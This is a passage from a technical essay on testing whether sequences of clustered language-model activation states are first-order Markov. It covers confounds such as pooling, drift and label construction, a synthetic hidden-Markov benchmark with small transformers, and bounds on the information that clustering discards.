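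The R² result doesn't test the Markov property, because no version of the model receives extra history to see whether it helps. R² measures how predictable a process is. A series of fair coin tosses is Markov and has an R² of zero, while a process with a long memory can be highly predictable from its current value alone. The switching model also estimates the current latent state from all the vectors so far, so some of the improvement could come from memory. Carson and Reisizadeh say that they computed these estimates with a procedure that normally uses the whole trace. If they used the whole trace here, the next vector influenced its own prediction, and the R² is too high.

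In a second experiment with longer traces, Carson and Reisizadeh collected about 3,000 responses of around 50 sentences from Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B, many of them with misleading prompts inserted along the way, and measured at each sentence how strongly the model endorsed a false claim. A switching model with three latent states predicted with 88% accuracy whether Llama-2-70B would endorse the claim at the end, compared with 68% for a recurrent neural network, which can use the whole history. The network also did worse at predicting the next vector and may simply have been poorly trained, so its lower accuracy doesn't show that the history is useless.

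They also simulated traces from the switching model, and the simulated final endorsement scores didn't differ significantly from the real ones (p > 0.3). This tests the model many steps ahead, which a one-step R² can't do. But a model can reproduce the overall spread of final scores and still mispredict which responses get which scores. A stricter test would group responses by their latent state at, say, sentence 10, and compare the predicted and actual states at sentences 20 and 30 within each group.

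## Signs of memory that have other causes

A failed test shows that earlier states help to predict the next one, but not why they help. The clusters may have discarded information that matters, as in the A1/A2/B chain. The same result can also appear when researchers pool different kinds of trace, when transition probabilities change during a response, or when the labelling method puts information about the past into the labels.

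### Pooling different kinds of trace

Suppose half of the traces draw each state independently, choosing A with probability 0.9 and B otherwise. The other half do the same, but choose A with probability 0.1. No trace has any memory. A researcher who adds up the counts from all the traces will nonetheless find the probabilities in the last column:

| Previous state, current state | A next, first kind | A next, second kind | A next, pooled |
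|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.89 |
| B, A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| A, B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| B, B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

Two As in a row are 81 times as likely in the first kind of trace as in the second, so a third A will probably follow. B followed by A is equally likely in both kinds, so it doesn't help to tell them apart. The previous state is useful only because it helps to identify the kind of trace. This false memory is 0.063 nats per transition, more than twice the real memory in the A1/A2/B chain. With 1,000 triples, G would be about 126.

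To control for this, researchers can fit each kind of trace separately, which removes the false memory completely in this example. With language models, they can group traces by model, prompt or outcome. Chang and colleagues gave one model the same science questions with three different prompts. One computation step was followed by another with probability 0.636 under the basic prompt, 0.549 when they also asked the model to be concise, and 0.536 when they asked it to explore several lines of reasoning first.

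Differences of this size create very little false memory. Across their whole study, the same probability was 0.734 in correct responses and 0.683 in incorrect ones. If both groups contributed equally many computation steps, pooling them would give 0.709 when the step before was also a computation and 0.706 when it wasn't. The gap in their second-order table is much larger, with 0.762 in the first case and roughly 0.60 in the second.

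Mixing models or datasets can't explain that gap either, because the table averages probabilities estimated separately for each model and dataset. Differences between questions could explain it, but only if the probability of repeating a computation step had a standard deviation of about 0.18 across responses. Across model-dataset pairs, the standard deviation is only 0.073. Individual questions may well vary more than these averages, so it would be worth collecting many responses to each question and fitting each question separately.

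Grouping traces by outcome can make a first-order chain look as if it has memory, because the outcome depends on what happened in the trace. Grouping by model or prompt doesn't have this problem. Suppose a first-order chain produces a correct answer only if it visits a verification state at least once. Among the correct responses, any trace that hasn't yet visited verification must do so later, so the transition probabilities now depend on whether the trace has already visited it.

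The count-preserving surrogates described earlier also protect against mistaking differences between pooled traces for memory, provided the researcher rearranges each trace separately. Each surrogate then keeps the transition counts of its own trace, so the surrogates preserve those differences. Surrogates simulated from the pooled matrix don't provide this protection.

A related problem is that the steps of one trace aren't independent pieces of evidence. Resampling whole traces solves this. Suppose a researcher has 20 traces of 50 steps, each equally likely to be of either kind above. Treating the 1,000 steps as independent gives the overall share of A a standard error of 0.016, while repeatedly drawing 20 whole traces at random with replacement would give about 0.09. Resampling shows whether a difference between two groups is larger than chance would produce, but it doesn't remove false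 memory.

### Drift within a response

Suppose that every trace chooses A with probability 0.9 in its first half and 0.1 in its second. Apart from the few triples that cross the midpoint, the counts are the same as before, so the same false memory appears. Grouping by model or prompt no longer helps, because all the traces change in the same way. The surrogates don't help either, because rearranging a trace mixes its early and late states.

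The mix of states changes over the course of a response. In PRISM, 98.2% of traces begin with a set-up step, although set-up has a long-run share of only 13.3%. This doesn't prove that the transition probabilities change, because a Markov chain with fixed transition probabilities can start in any state. According to the published matrix, the share of set-up steps should fall to about 16% by the fourth step. If it stays much higher in real traces, a single first-order matrix is wrong for the opening steps.

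Activation vectors also contain information about position. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) recorded the vector just before each "Step" marker in mathematics answers from three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and trained linear classifiers to recognise the step number. The classifier for step 1 was more than 99% accurate at every layer. On responses without a prescribed format, the classifiers for steps 1 to 5 were between 83% and 93% accurate at the best layer, compared with about 59% for classifiers trained on shuffled labels. K-means clusters could therefore easily reflect position in part.

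To control for drift, researchers can fit the early and late parts of responses separately and check whether the previous state still improves held-out predictions within each part. A finer control uses a different transition matrix for every position, as *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (2026) does in its theoretical model of reasoning, but the number of probabilities to estimate grows quickly. With 12 clusters, two matrices have 264 free probabilities, and ten have 1,320, nearly as many as a second-order chain.

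Brain researchers usually have one long recording per person, so they compare blocks of it. von Wegner and colleagues tested whether the transition matrix stayed constant across blocks of 2, 4, 10, 20 and 40 seconds. A slowly changing latent state can also make blocks differ, so this test alone can't separate drift from memory. Language model researchers have an advantage because they can collect thousands of responses and compare them at the same step.

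However, the right way to define position isn't always clear. Correct responses in PRISM average 149 steps and incorrect ones 265, so the second half begins at around step 75 in one group and step 133 in the other. In failed responses of at least 100 steps, the model typically first states an answer 28% of the way through, and about 90% of the later steps are something other than a final answer. If stating an answer changes how the model behaves afterwards, that is real memory of an earlier event, but splitting responses into early and late parts could make it look like drift. Researchers can check this by aligning traces at the first answer as well as at the start.

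Dwell times may provide another clue. *Unsupervised identification of rat behavioral motifs across timescales* (2017) reports that sequences of rat movements deviated from the Chapman–Kolmogorov relation, although the duration of each movement followed an exponential distribution, the continuous-time counterpart of the geometric distribution. One explanation it proposes is that the transition rules changed over time. If so, the changes must have mostly affected which movement came next, because large changes in the chance of a movement ending would have distorted the durations too. But the process with clusters D to G has the same two properties without any drift, so they don't prove that the rules changed.

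Fitting a hidden Markov model doesn't settle the matter either. Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017), in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, simulated animal movements with exactly two latent states, then let AIC and BIC choose between two and five. They ran 100 simulations of each kind, with 5,000 observations in each. These are the shares in which each criterion chose too many states:

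| What the fitted model ignored | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63% | 0% |
| Switching probabilities that varied with time of day | 100% | 86% |
| Differences in typical speed between animals | 97% | 21% |
| Second-order memory | 100% | 98% |

An extra latent state can therefore reflect drift, differences between individuals or real memory. The AIC figures are less informative because AIC usually chose too many states even when the model was correct.

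### Labels that contain the past

Sometimes the researcher's own calculations put history into the states. For example, Yu and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both cluster eigenvalues computed from a running total of the Gram matrices of all steps so far. Adding a Gram matrix can never lower an eigenvalue, so these features can only stay the same or grow as the response gets longer. K-means will then tend to group steps by how much text came before them.

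The published averages fit this explanation. In all nine combinations of model and dataset that Yu and colleagues tabulate, the cluster that occurs latest on average has a mean position between step 6.35 and step 6.56. It would be surprising if three models reached the same kind of reasoning at almost the same point in both mathematics and everyday questions. Simulated traces usually visit the clusters in the right order, but this is also less impressive if the order is built into the features.

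A running total can create strong but false signs of memory. Suppose every step adds the same amount of text, and each cluster covers three steps' worth. Every visit then lasts exactly three steps, whatever the model is doing. A first-order matrix gives a one-in-three chance of leaving at each step, but the true chance is zero at the first two steps and one at the third. Knowing the state before the current one would improve predictions by 0.17 nats per transition, more than six times the gain in the A1/A2/B chain.

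The simplest control is to repeat the test with features computed from each step alone and divided by that step's number of tokens. Researchers could also shuffle the steps before calculating the running total. If the clusters still follow position after shuffling, the running total is causing the pattern.

Smoothing labels over time has a similar effect. Replacing each result in a sequence of fair coin tosses with the majority among itself and its two neighbours doubles the average run from two steps to four. The dwell times are also no longer geometric. 25% of runs last one step and 12.5% last two, whereas a first-order chain with the same average would have 18.75% lasting two.

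A comparison of first and second order would not detect the memory in the smoothed tosses, because the chance of a repeat is 0.75 whatever the state before the current one was. The memory appears only one step further back. After two equal states, the chance of another is 0.83 if the state before them was different and 0.72 if it was the same. Decoding labels under a Markov model, as Harrasse and colleagues do, can also smooth them. A fair comparison applies the same smoothing to the surrogates.

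Filling in missing values can also create artificial clusters. An experimenter replying to *Mapping Hidden-State Attractors in TinyLlama*, a post on the Hugging Face forum, describes clustering the tokens of 24 responses from a small chat model into five groups. The features included how far the activation vector had moved since the previous token and how sharply its path was turning. The first token of a response has neither value, and the second token has no value for turning. The experimenter initially filled these gaps with zeros, and k-means produced one cluster containing only first tokens and another containing only second tokens. Both clusters disappeared when the experimenter excluded the first two tokens of each response.

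Two of the five states only marked the start of the response, and the first always led to the second. Even without the zeros, features that measure movement contain information about earlier tokens. When the forum experimenter clustered the activation vectors alone, the result barely matched the full clustering (an agreement of about 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match). Clustering only the measures of movement and output confidence gave an agreement of about 0.85 with the full clustering. A test on the full clusters would therefore provide little evidence about the activation vectors themselves.

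### Layer, splitting rule and number of clusters

Other choices, such as which layer to use, have no single right answer, so the best a researcher can do is vary them. In the study by Sun and colleagues, the classifier for step 5 was only 58% to 77% accurate at layer 0, depending on the version of the model, and passed 90% only after layer 6. Clusters from a shallow layer might therefore merge steps that clusters from a deeper layer would separate. Also at layer 0, the classifier for the point just before the final answer was over 99% accurate for the reasoning version, compared with 80% for the ordinary chat version. A difference between two models at one layer may therefore disappear at another.

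The rule for splitting text also matters. When Sun and colleagues did not specify a format for the chat version's answers to school mathematics questions, 64.5% of responses used numbered steps, averaging 4.6 steps, and 8.9% were single blocks of text, averaging 7.7 sentences. PRISM splits responses at blank lines, so it would treat each of those blocks as one step.

Splitting the text too finely can create memory in the state sequence. Suppose the sentences form a first-order chain, and a new rule cuts each sentence into two pieces that land in the same cluster. A B B C becomes A A B B B B C C. Every visit to a state now lasts an even number of steps, so the first step of a visit is always followed by a repeat. A first-order transition matrix can't represent this pattern, even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

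A measured dwell time, such as five sentences in one state, depends partly on how many clusters, or states, the researcher allows. *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking* (2026) fitted models with increasing numbers of latent states to conversations. The fit kept improving, but the average stay in a state fell sharply beyond about four states, and states added beyond eight mostly captured very short stays, some of a single utterance.

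Using more clusters can also turn a failed test into a pass. The additional clusters may separate contexts that a coarser clustering merged, which removes real memory. They may also leave too little data in each cluster for the test to detect the memory that remains, which is another reason to report the estimated memory in nats.

The rejections that von Wegner and colleagues found held under all five clustering algorithms. However, they kept the number of clusters at four throughout, and they note that the values of their measures depend on it. Studies of language models would ideally repeat the test across several layers, splitting rules and cluster numbers, and report the whole range of results. A pass would be almost meaningless if a study reported only the combination that looked most Markov.

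### Passing for the wrong reason

A sequence can also pass a test when it shouldn't, most simply because there is too little data. In the one-second segments of sleep mentioned earlier, Wiemers and colleagues couldn't reject second order for anyone. But with four states, a test of second order against third has 144 degrees of freedom, more than half the number of samples in each segment. Running the test on simulated traces with known memory, matched to the real ones in number and length, can show how often it misses that memory.

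Uninformative clusters also pass. If every sentence belongs to one cluster, the trace is A A A A, which satisfies the Markov property. Labels assigned at random pass too, because the current state doesn't help predict the next. X reports a realistic version of this problem in small transformers. In the hardest setting, a first-order model, which uses the current cluster state, reduced held-out log loss by only 0.00035 nats relative to a zero-order model, and adding the previous state made predictions slightly worse. In the easiest setting, the first-order model's reduction was 0.104 nats.

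Anyone who reports that the previous state adds nothing should therefore also report how much the current state adds. The TinyLlama experiment suggests that the current state could also add little when the states are token-level clusters from a real language model. A token stayed in the previous token's cluster about 26.5% of the time, compared with 24.3% after shuffling.

Pooling traces can hide memory as well as create it. Suppose that in half of the traces each state matches the one two steps earlier with probability 0.9, and in the other half with probability 0.1. Both halves have strong second-order memory, at 0.368 nats per transition. But in the pooled counts every probability is 0.5, so the sequence passes the Markov test no matter how many traces the researcher collects.

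## A benchmark where the true states are known

With a real language model, nobody knows the true states, so it is hard to tell whether a sequence has passed or failed a test for the right reason. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, X gets around this by training small networks on sequences from a known process. The process is a hidden Markov model with six visible symbols and four latent states, which are the true states. They follow this matrix:

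| From | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The true states are exactly first-order, so any memory in the clusters must come from somewhere else.

Three conditions share this matrix but differ in how well the symbols identify the state. In the easy condition, states 1, 2 and 3 each produce one particular symbol with a probability of 0.72 or 0.78. In the medium condition, these probabilities are between 0.35 and 0.65. In the hard condition, no state produces any symbol with a probability above 0.25, so a single symbol gives very little information about the state.

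X trained 15 two-layer transformers, five in each condition, with different random seeds. Training stopped once a network's log loss on validation sequences was within 0.02 nats of the best possible, so poor learning can't explain the results. X then recorded the activation vectors after the second layer for 800 new sequences of 40 symbols. It fitted k-means with four clusters to 480 of these sequences and held out 160 for the final measurements.

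### Memory from imperfect labels

X compared orders by held-out log loss and also measured how often the clusters matched the true states:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the current cluster (nats) | 0.104 | 0.0323 | 0.00035 |
| Further gain from the previous cluster (nats) | 0.0106 | 0.0049 | slightly negative |
| Clusters that match the true state | 49% | 43% | 29% |
| Best possible match, given the visible symbols | 56% | 52% | 38% |

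For the true states, the first gain would be about 0.32 nats and the second would be zero. The clusters keep about a third of the first-order structure in the easy condition, a tenth in the medium condition and a thousandth in the hard one. They also show memory beyond one step in the easy and medium conditions. The slight loss in the hard condition is about what estimation error would produce, since estimating the second-order table's 36 extra probabilities from this much data adds an error of roughly 0.001 nats.

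The best possible match is low because the network has to predict each state before it receives the symbol that the state produces. Even someone who knew the previous true state would guess the next one correctly only 62% of the time. In the hard condition, the clusters do worse than always guessing state 3, the most common state, which would be right about 37% of the time.

Wrong labels create memory in the label sequence because the previous label helps to show whether the current one is right. Suppose two true states each repeat with probability 0.9, and a label is correct 80% of the time, independently at each step. If the last two labels are both A, the current state is very probably A, and the next label is A with probability 0.70. If the labels are B and then A, the current label is more likely to be wrong, and the probability falls to 0.54. The previous label adds 0.013 nats of information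 about the next label beyond what the current label gives, although the true states are first-order Markov. X's labelling errors aren't independent, because neighbouring activation vectors depend on many of the same symbols, but they can create memory in the same way.

As with merged states, such memory usually has no finite order. *The Many Roads to Synchrony* (James, Mahoney and colleagues, 2010) surveyed small processes of this kind and found that most had infinite order.

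The clusters in the hard condition show no memory because they contain almost no information about the true state, a risk described in the previous section. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) reports another way for memory to go undetected. Mysore added noise to the observations of simulated control systems and scored how much adding earlier observations improved predictions. In eight of 16 settings, the score fell as the noise became more persistent, when it should have risen. According to Mysore, the flexible model meant to remove first-order structure had absorbed part of the signal.

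### Recovering the true transition matrix

X also checked whether the clusters' transition matrix resembles the true one, after matching each cluster to a true state using the known states of the 480 sequences. It computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence for each row, which is the average of ln(true probability / recovered probability) weighted by the true probabilities, and then averaged the results over the four rows. A perfect match scores zero, and a matrix with 0.25 in every cell would score 0.367.

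| Source of the labels | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Trained network, labels shuffled | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Random labels | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| Last four symbols | 1.032 | 0.964 | 0.779 |

The shuffled labels rule out cluster frequencies alone as the explanation for the good scores. The random labels show what the procedure produces from no information. Trained networks clearly beat both controls in the easy and medium conditions, but not in the hard one.

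The most revealing control is an untrained network with the same design but random weights. In the easy condition, it does about as well as the trained network (p = 0.32), so the matrix recovered in that condition is not evidence that the trained network learned the states. In the medium condition, training improves the score by 0.049 on average (p = 0.009), which is evidence that learning contributed to the result.

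An untrained network can do this well because its activation vectors still depend on the symbols it has just received. In the easy condition, the last symbol alone is nearly enough. Suppose we ignore the network and label each position by the last symbol, with the three most common symbols as separate groups and the three rarest as a fourth. X's published probabilities are enough to calculate how this labelling would score in long sequences:

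| Easy condition | X's clusters | Last symbol only |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that match the true state | 49.1% | 49.7% |
| Divergence from the true matrix | 0.114 | 0.115 |
| Gain from the current label (nats) | 0.104 | 0.102 |
| Further gain from the previous label (nats) | 0.0106 | 0.0095 |

The close agreement doesn't prove that the clusters are just groups of symbols, but nothing in these four results requires a more complicated explanation.

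It also suggests where the memory in the easy condition comes from. In the last-symbol labelling, more than half of the memory comes from the group of rare symbols. That label gives little information about the true state, so the label before it helps a lot in predicting the next one. After a rare symbol, the chance that symbol 1 comes next is 0.35 if the symbol before the rare one was 1, and 0.11 if it was 4.

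The control based on the last four symbols doesn't rule this out. It scores worse than a matrix with equal probabilities everywhere, so k-means evidently grouped the four-symbol histories poorly. A control based only on the last symbol would have been more informative.

In the medium condition, symbols 1 and 2 are both evidence for state 1, while 5 and 6 are both evidence for state 3. Grouping each pair and leaving symbols 3 and 4 separate would give a divergence of about 0.189. An untrained network has no information about which symbols belong together. Part of the effect of training here may be to give similar vectors to symbols with similar implications.

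X also used a linear formula to recover the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the four true states. Vectors from trained and untrained networks worked about equally well in all three conditions. The last four symbols worked slightly better than the vectors in the easy condition and much better in the other two. Recovering a quantity from a network's vectors therefore doesn't show that the network learned to compute it.

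Larger models have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on activations from language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and from versions of the same models with random weights. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. In many settings, automatic explanations of the features scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. The random models' features tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, much as clusters in an untrained network could follow the last symbol.

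### A sparse autoencoder and a second matrix

X also tried a sparse autoencoder, in case k-means was failing because the vectors mixed several features. The autoencoder didn't improve the recovered matrix. But X tested only one configuration, with 128 features and two passes through the 480 sequences, so the result is weak evidence about autoencoders in general.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) used a more elaborate method, which grouped an autoencoder's features before looking for states, and validated it on a transformer trained on a known hidden Markov model. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, the method produced 13 candidate groups. Five passed at least one of two statistical checks, and none of the artificial comparison groups did. Levinson calls this preliminary evidence, and it concerns how the vectors are arranged rather than the order in which they occur.

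X repeated the analysis with a second transition matrix, in which each state repeats with probability 0.58 and otherwise usually moves to the next state in a cycle. The results again depended on how much the symbols revealed about the true states, so this dependence isn't specific to the first matrix.

### Changing the activation vectors

Clusters could match the true states and still have nothing to do with the network's predictions. X tested this by replacing the activation vector at one position with a vector from another sequence, and measuring how far the predicted symbol probabilities moved:

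| Replacement vector | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same cluster | 0.0087 | 0.0073 | 0.0010 |
| From a different cluster | 0.2356 | 0.0795 | 0.0030 |

Replacing a vector with one from a different cluster changed the prediction more than replacing it with one from the same cluster: 27 times as much in the easy condition, 11 times in the medium one and three times in the hard one. The clusters are therefore not arbitrary with respect to the predictions. X treats the hard result as a small effect, although the difference had the same sign in all five runs. It is small partly because the true states in that condition produce such similar symbols that no replacement could change the prediction much.

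In a second test, X replaced the vector at position 12 with a cluster's average vector and compared the prediction with the symbol probabilities of the matching true state. In the easy condition, the divergence was 0.785 with no change, 0.323 with the correct average and 0.938 with the average of a wrong cluster. In the medium condition, the figures were 0.385, 0.188 and 0.394. Only the correct average lowered the divergence in these two conditions, so the improvement doesn't come from replacing the vector alone. In the hard condition, the correct average lost this advantage.

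Even the correct average can't be expected to reach zero. The true state is certain in the target, but the best possible predictor never assigns more than 70% probability to any next state.

The network may also never produce an average vector on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that several popular ways of editing vectors, including simple shifts along an average direction, move them away from their natural distribution. The swaps between sequences are stronger evidence because every replacement is a vector the network produced.

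However, both tests changed the output of the second of two layers. After that layer, the network only turns the vector into symbol probabilities, so a swap gives one position another position's prediction and can't affect later positions. The tests show that vectors in the same cluster lead to similar predictions for the next symbol, but not that the network uses these states to keep track of the sequence. Replacing vectors after the first layer and following the cluster states at later positions would be a better test of that.

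### How far the results extend

X gave k-means the correct number of states, which nobody would know for a language model. It also used the true states to name the clusters, which affects the comparison with the true matrix but not the log losses.

All the main results come from one layer, and the p-values are rough because each condition had only five runs. X added the log-loss comparison, the untrained control for the transition matrix, and the second matrix after the main experiment, so they were not part of the original plan. X also says that the results do not support describing the networks' whole computation as first-order, and that they imply nothing about large models trained on natural language.

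Some related experiments come closer to real language models but omit the order test. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* examines six open models with up to nine billion parameters. Their vectors contain information about the states of known processes, but the study did not cluster the vectors or count transitions.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary prose. Jerpelea nudged a language model's activation vectors in one of eight directions at each token as it wrote 400,000 short documents. The active direction followed a first-order Markov chain arranged in a ring, staying the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moving to a neighbour. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on the text alone. A linear formula applied to the new model's activation vectors identified the active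 direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process.

At first, the average vectors for the eight directions also seemed to form a ring. Jerpelea realised that memory could cause this, because just after a switch, a vector may still contain traces of the previous direction, which is always a neighbour on the ring. When Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first switch in each document, the ring disappeared from the two axes along which the averages varied most, although a weaker ring remained elsewhere. If such traces led k-means to group some vectors by the previous direction as well as the current one, the cluster states would show memory even though the planted variable has none. Jerpelea's text would be good for repeating X's order test because it comes with the true state of every token.

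## What a failed test says about discarded information

If pooling, drift and the labelling method can't explain a failed test, the clusters have probably discarded information that affects what comes next. The amount of memory in the trace gives only a minimum for how much they discarded, and it doesn't show where the information went.

### Why measured memory is a lower bound

Let the full state be everything a language model can use at some point in a response, meaning the text so far and the activation vectors at every layer and position. Two differences in entropy then matter:

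memory = H(next | current) − H(next | current, earlier)

discarded information = H(next | current) − H(next | full state)

Here "current", "earlier" and "next" are cluster states. K-means assigns each label from an activation vector, so the full state already determines the current label and all earlier ones. Someone who knew the full state would learn nothing from the labels:

H(next | full state) = H(next | full state, current, earlier)

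Knowing less can never reduce the average uncertainty, so dropping the full state from the right-hand side gives

H(next | full state) ≤ H(next | current, earlier)

Subtracting both sides from H(next | current) reverses the inequality:

memory ≤ discarded information

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) prove in *Computational Mechanics* that no grouping of a process's possible histories predicts its future better than the histories themselves.

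In the A1/A2/B chain, the current label leaves 0.475 nats of uncertainty about the next label. Knowing all the earlier labels as well reduces this to 0.446 nats, so the memory in the trace is 0.029 nats. Knowing whether the chain is in A1 or A2 would reduce the uncertainty to 0.379 nats, so merging the two states discards 0.096 nats, more than three times the memory in the trace.

The bound applies to the true memory, so researchers need to correct their estimates for chance before applying it. It still holds when the apparent memory comes from pooling different prompts, because the full state includes the prompt, but the discarded information may then be only which prompt the model received. The bound can fail when labels are computed from the whole trace, as in the procedure of Harrasse and colleagues. An earlier label may then contain information about sentences the model hasn't written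 yet, which the full state does not include.

### How a trace can pass anyway

A small change to the A1/A2/B chain removes all the memory and makes the loss larger:

| From | to A1 | to A2 | to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| A2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Whenever this chain moves to A, it is equally likely to land in A1 or A2, whatever happened before, so earlier labels don't help identify which one it is in. The chance that B follows A is always 0.5, so the merged trace is exactly first-order and would pass the test with any amount of data. But A1 and A2 have very different chances of leading to B, and merging them discards 0.128 nats per transition, more than in the original chain.

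Clustering can also discard facts that have no effect on later clusters. Suppose a model calculates 17 × 24 during a long problem. In one response it gets 408, the correct answer, and in another it gets 418 and doesn't correct it. Both responses might go through the same sequence of clusters for computation, checking and answering but end with different answers, and no test on the cluster sequence could detect the difference.

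To check for this kind of loss, researchers have to predict something other than the next cluster state, such as the next token or whether the final answer is correct. They make the prediction once from the cluster state and once from the activation vector. If the vector gives much more accurate predictions, the clusters discard information relevant to that prediction, even if their trace is perfectly Markov.

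### Finding where the loss happens

When a trace does fail, the information could have been in the current activation vector and disappeared in the clustering, or it could have been missing from that vector in the first place. Three predictions of the next cluster state can distinguish these cases. They use

1. the current label,
2. the current activation vector, and
3. the current vector plus earlier labels.

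The drop in held-out log loss from the first prediction to the second is the clustering gap, which estimates the information that clustering discarded. The drop from the second to the third is the history gap, which estimates the information in earlier labels that is missing from the current vector. The model may still have this information at earlier positions, where attention can retrieve it.

Two versions of the A1/A2/B chain show the difference. In one, the activation vectors distinguish A1 from A2 and k-means ignores the distinction. In the other, the vectors are identical, and the model looks back at earlier text to determine which state it is in. These are the ideal losses in nats:

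| Information used | Vectors differ | Vectors identical |
|---|---|---|
| Current label | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Current vector | 0.379 | 0.475 |
| Current vector and earlier labels | 0.379 | 0.446 |

Both versions produce the same traces, so every test on the labels gives the same result. Better clusters would solve the problem in the first version, but no clustering of the current vectors could solve it in the second, because those vectors don't contain the missing information.

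The held-out comparison works as before. A table of counts is enough to predict from the current label, but predicting from the vector requires a classifier, such as logistic regression or a small neural network. It helps to give the classifier the current label too. The label adds no information beyond the vector, but a simple classifier may be unable to reconstruct the cluster boundaries.

The vectors have many dimensions relative to the number of transitions in most datasets. Okcu and colleagues use vectors of 2,880 numbers and 12 clusters, so logistic regression on the full vector has 31,691 free weights. With only 10,000 transitions, it would overfit badly unless the researcher penalized large weights. Using the 100 principal components instead reduces this to 1,111 weights. If the full vector predicts better than these components, the dimensionality reduction discarded predictive information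 before k-means began.

Both gaps depend on how good the predictors are. Suppose the next state is A if two earlier coin tosses matched and B if they didn't, and the vector records each toss along its own direction. Logistic regression on the vector can't do better than guessing, with a loss of 0.693 nats, because neither toss alone is informative. A small neural network could predict the state perfectly. For the same vectors, the clustering gap would be zero with logistic regression and 0.693 nats with the network.

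A weak classifier can also make the history gap too large, since earlier labels may supply information that the classifier failed to extract from the vector. If the classifier makes poor use of the earlier labels, the gap may be too small. Researchers should therefore try stronger classifiers and more data until the estimates settle. They can also compare the sum of the two gaps with the memory in the trace. With ideal predictors, the sum is at least as large as the memory, because the vector plus earlier labels contains everything that the current label plus earlier labels does. If the measured memory is clearly larger than the sum, the classifiers are too weak.

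Even a real history gap doesn't prove that the information was at an earlier position, since it might be in another layer at the current position. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) report such a case in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained a small transformer on groups of three binary symbols, where the first two are random and the third shows whether they differ. An ideal observer who doesn't know where the groups begin can be in 36 states of knowledge, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol.

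Shai and colleagues could recover the 36 states with a linear formula from the joined vectors of all layers, but not from the final layer's vector alone. Their explanation is that the final layer only has to produce the next symbol, so the model can drop distinctions that matter only for later symbols. Adding the other layers' vectors for the current position as a fourth set of inputs would show whether something similar happens in a clustered trace.

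### Activation regimes within one kind of step

Chang and colleagues partly make the first comparison. Their states are categories of text, such as set-up and computation, but they also cluster activation vectors within each category. They fit a Gaussian mixture to the vectors from every layer at a step's first token and call its components regimes. They estimate how the next category depends on the regime of the final layer's vector.

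For set-up steps, the probabilities of the next category are:

| Regime | Set-up | Computation | Verification | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 35% | 46% | 14% | 5% |
| R1 | 80% | 9% | 11% | 0% |
| R3 | 69% | 25% | 3% | 4% |
| R4 | 22% | 62% | 9% | 6% |

A set-up step in regime R1 is more than twice as likely to lead to another set-up step as one in R0. The set-up category therefore merges steps with different transition probabilities, which violates the lumpability condition. I've left out two of the six regimes because the published tables are inconsistent about them. For example, one table gives R5 a 99% chance of more set-up, while another gives it zero for every category, perhaps because no set-up steps ended there.

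These figures come from one model, Bespoke-Stratos-7B, answering the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond. The table also doesn't give the number of steps in each regime, so the size of the loss is hard to judge. If R0 and R1 were equally common and the only regimes, knowing the regime would add 0.13 nats of information per set-up step. But 57.5% of set-up steps would then lead to more set-up, whereas only 38% did in one run with this model and dataset. To match the 38% with only these two regimes, R1 would have to account for about 7% of set-up steps, and knowing the regime would add only 0.03 nats. The true value could be higher, because steps in R4 could offset a larger share of steps in R1.

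Chang and colleagues describe transitions from computation steps as relatively consistent across regimes. Their table doesn't support this very well, since the chance that a computation step is followed by another ranges from zero in R2 to 99% in R1. Some of these extremes may come from regimes with few steps.

The regimes may also carry some of the same information as earlier labels. In the second-order table, which averages over all models and datasets, a set-up step leads to another with probability 0.534 if the step before it was also set-up, but only 0.236 if that step was computation. R1 might just be common in the middle of a long set-up. Predicting the next category from the regime and the previous category together would show whether each adds information the other lacks.

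The choice of token matters too. At a step's first token, the model hasn't yet written the rest of the step. The vector there may encode some of what follows, but a vector from the last token might predict the next category considerably better.

### Repairing the states

The obvious repair is to split a cluster whose members have different futures. Another is to treat each pair of consecutive labels as one state, which gives a second-order model. A third is to fit a hidden Markov model to the labels. In the A1/A2/B chain, with unlimited data and vectors that distinguish A1 from A2, the repairs would do this well:

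| Repair | Log loss (nats) | Share of discarded information recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.475 | 0% |
| Add the previous label | 0.449 | 27% |
| Hidden Markov model on the labels | 0.446 | 30% |
| Split A using the vectors | 0.379 | 100% |

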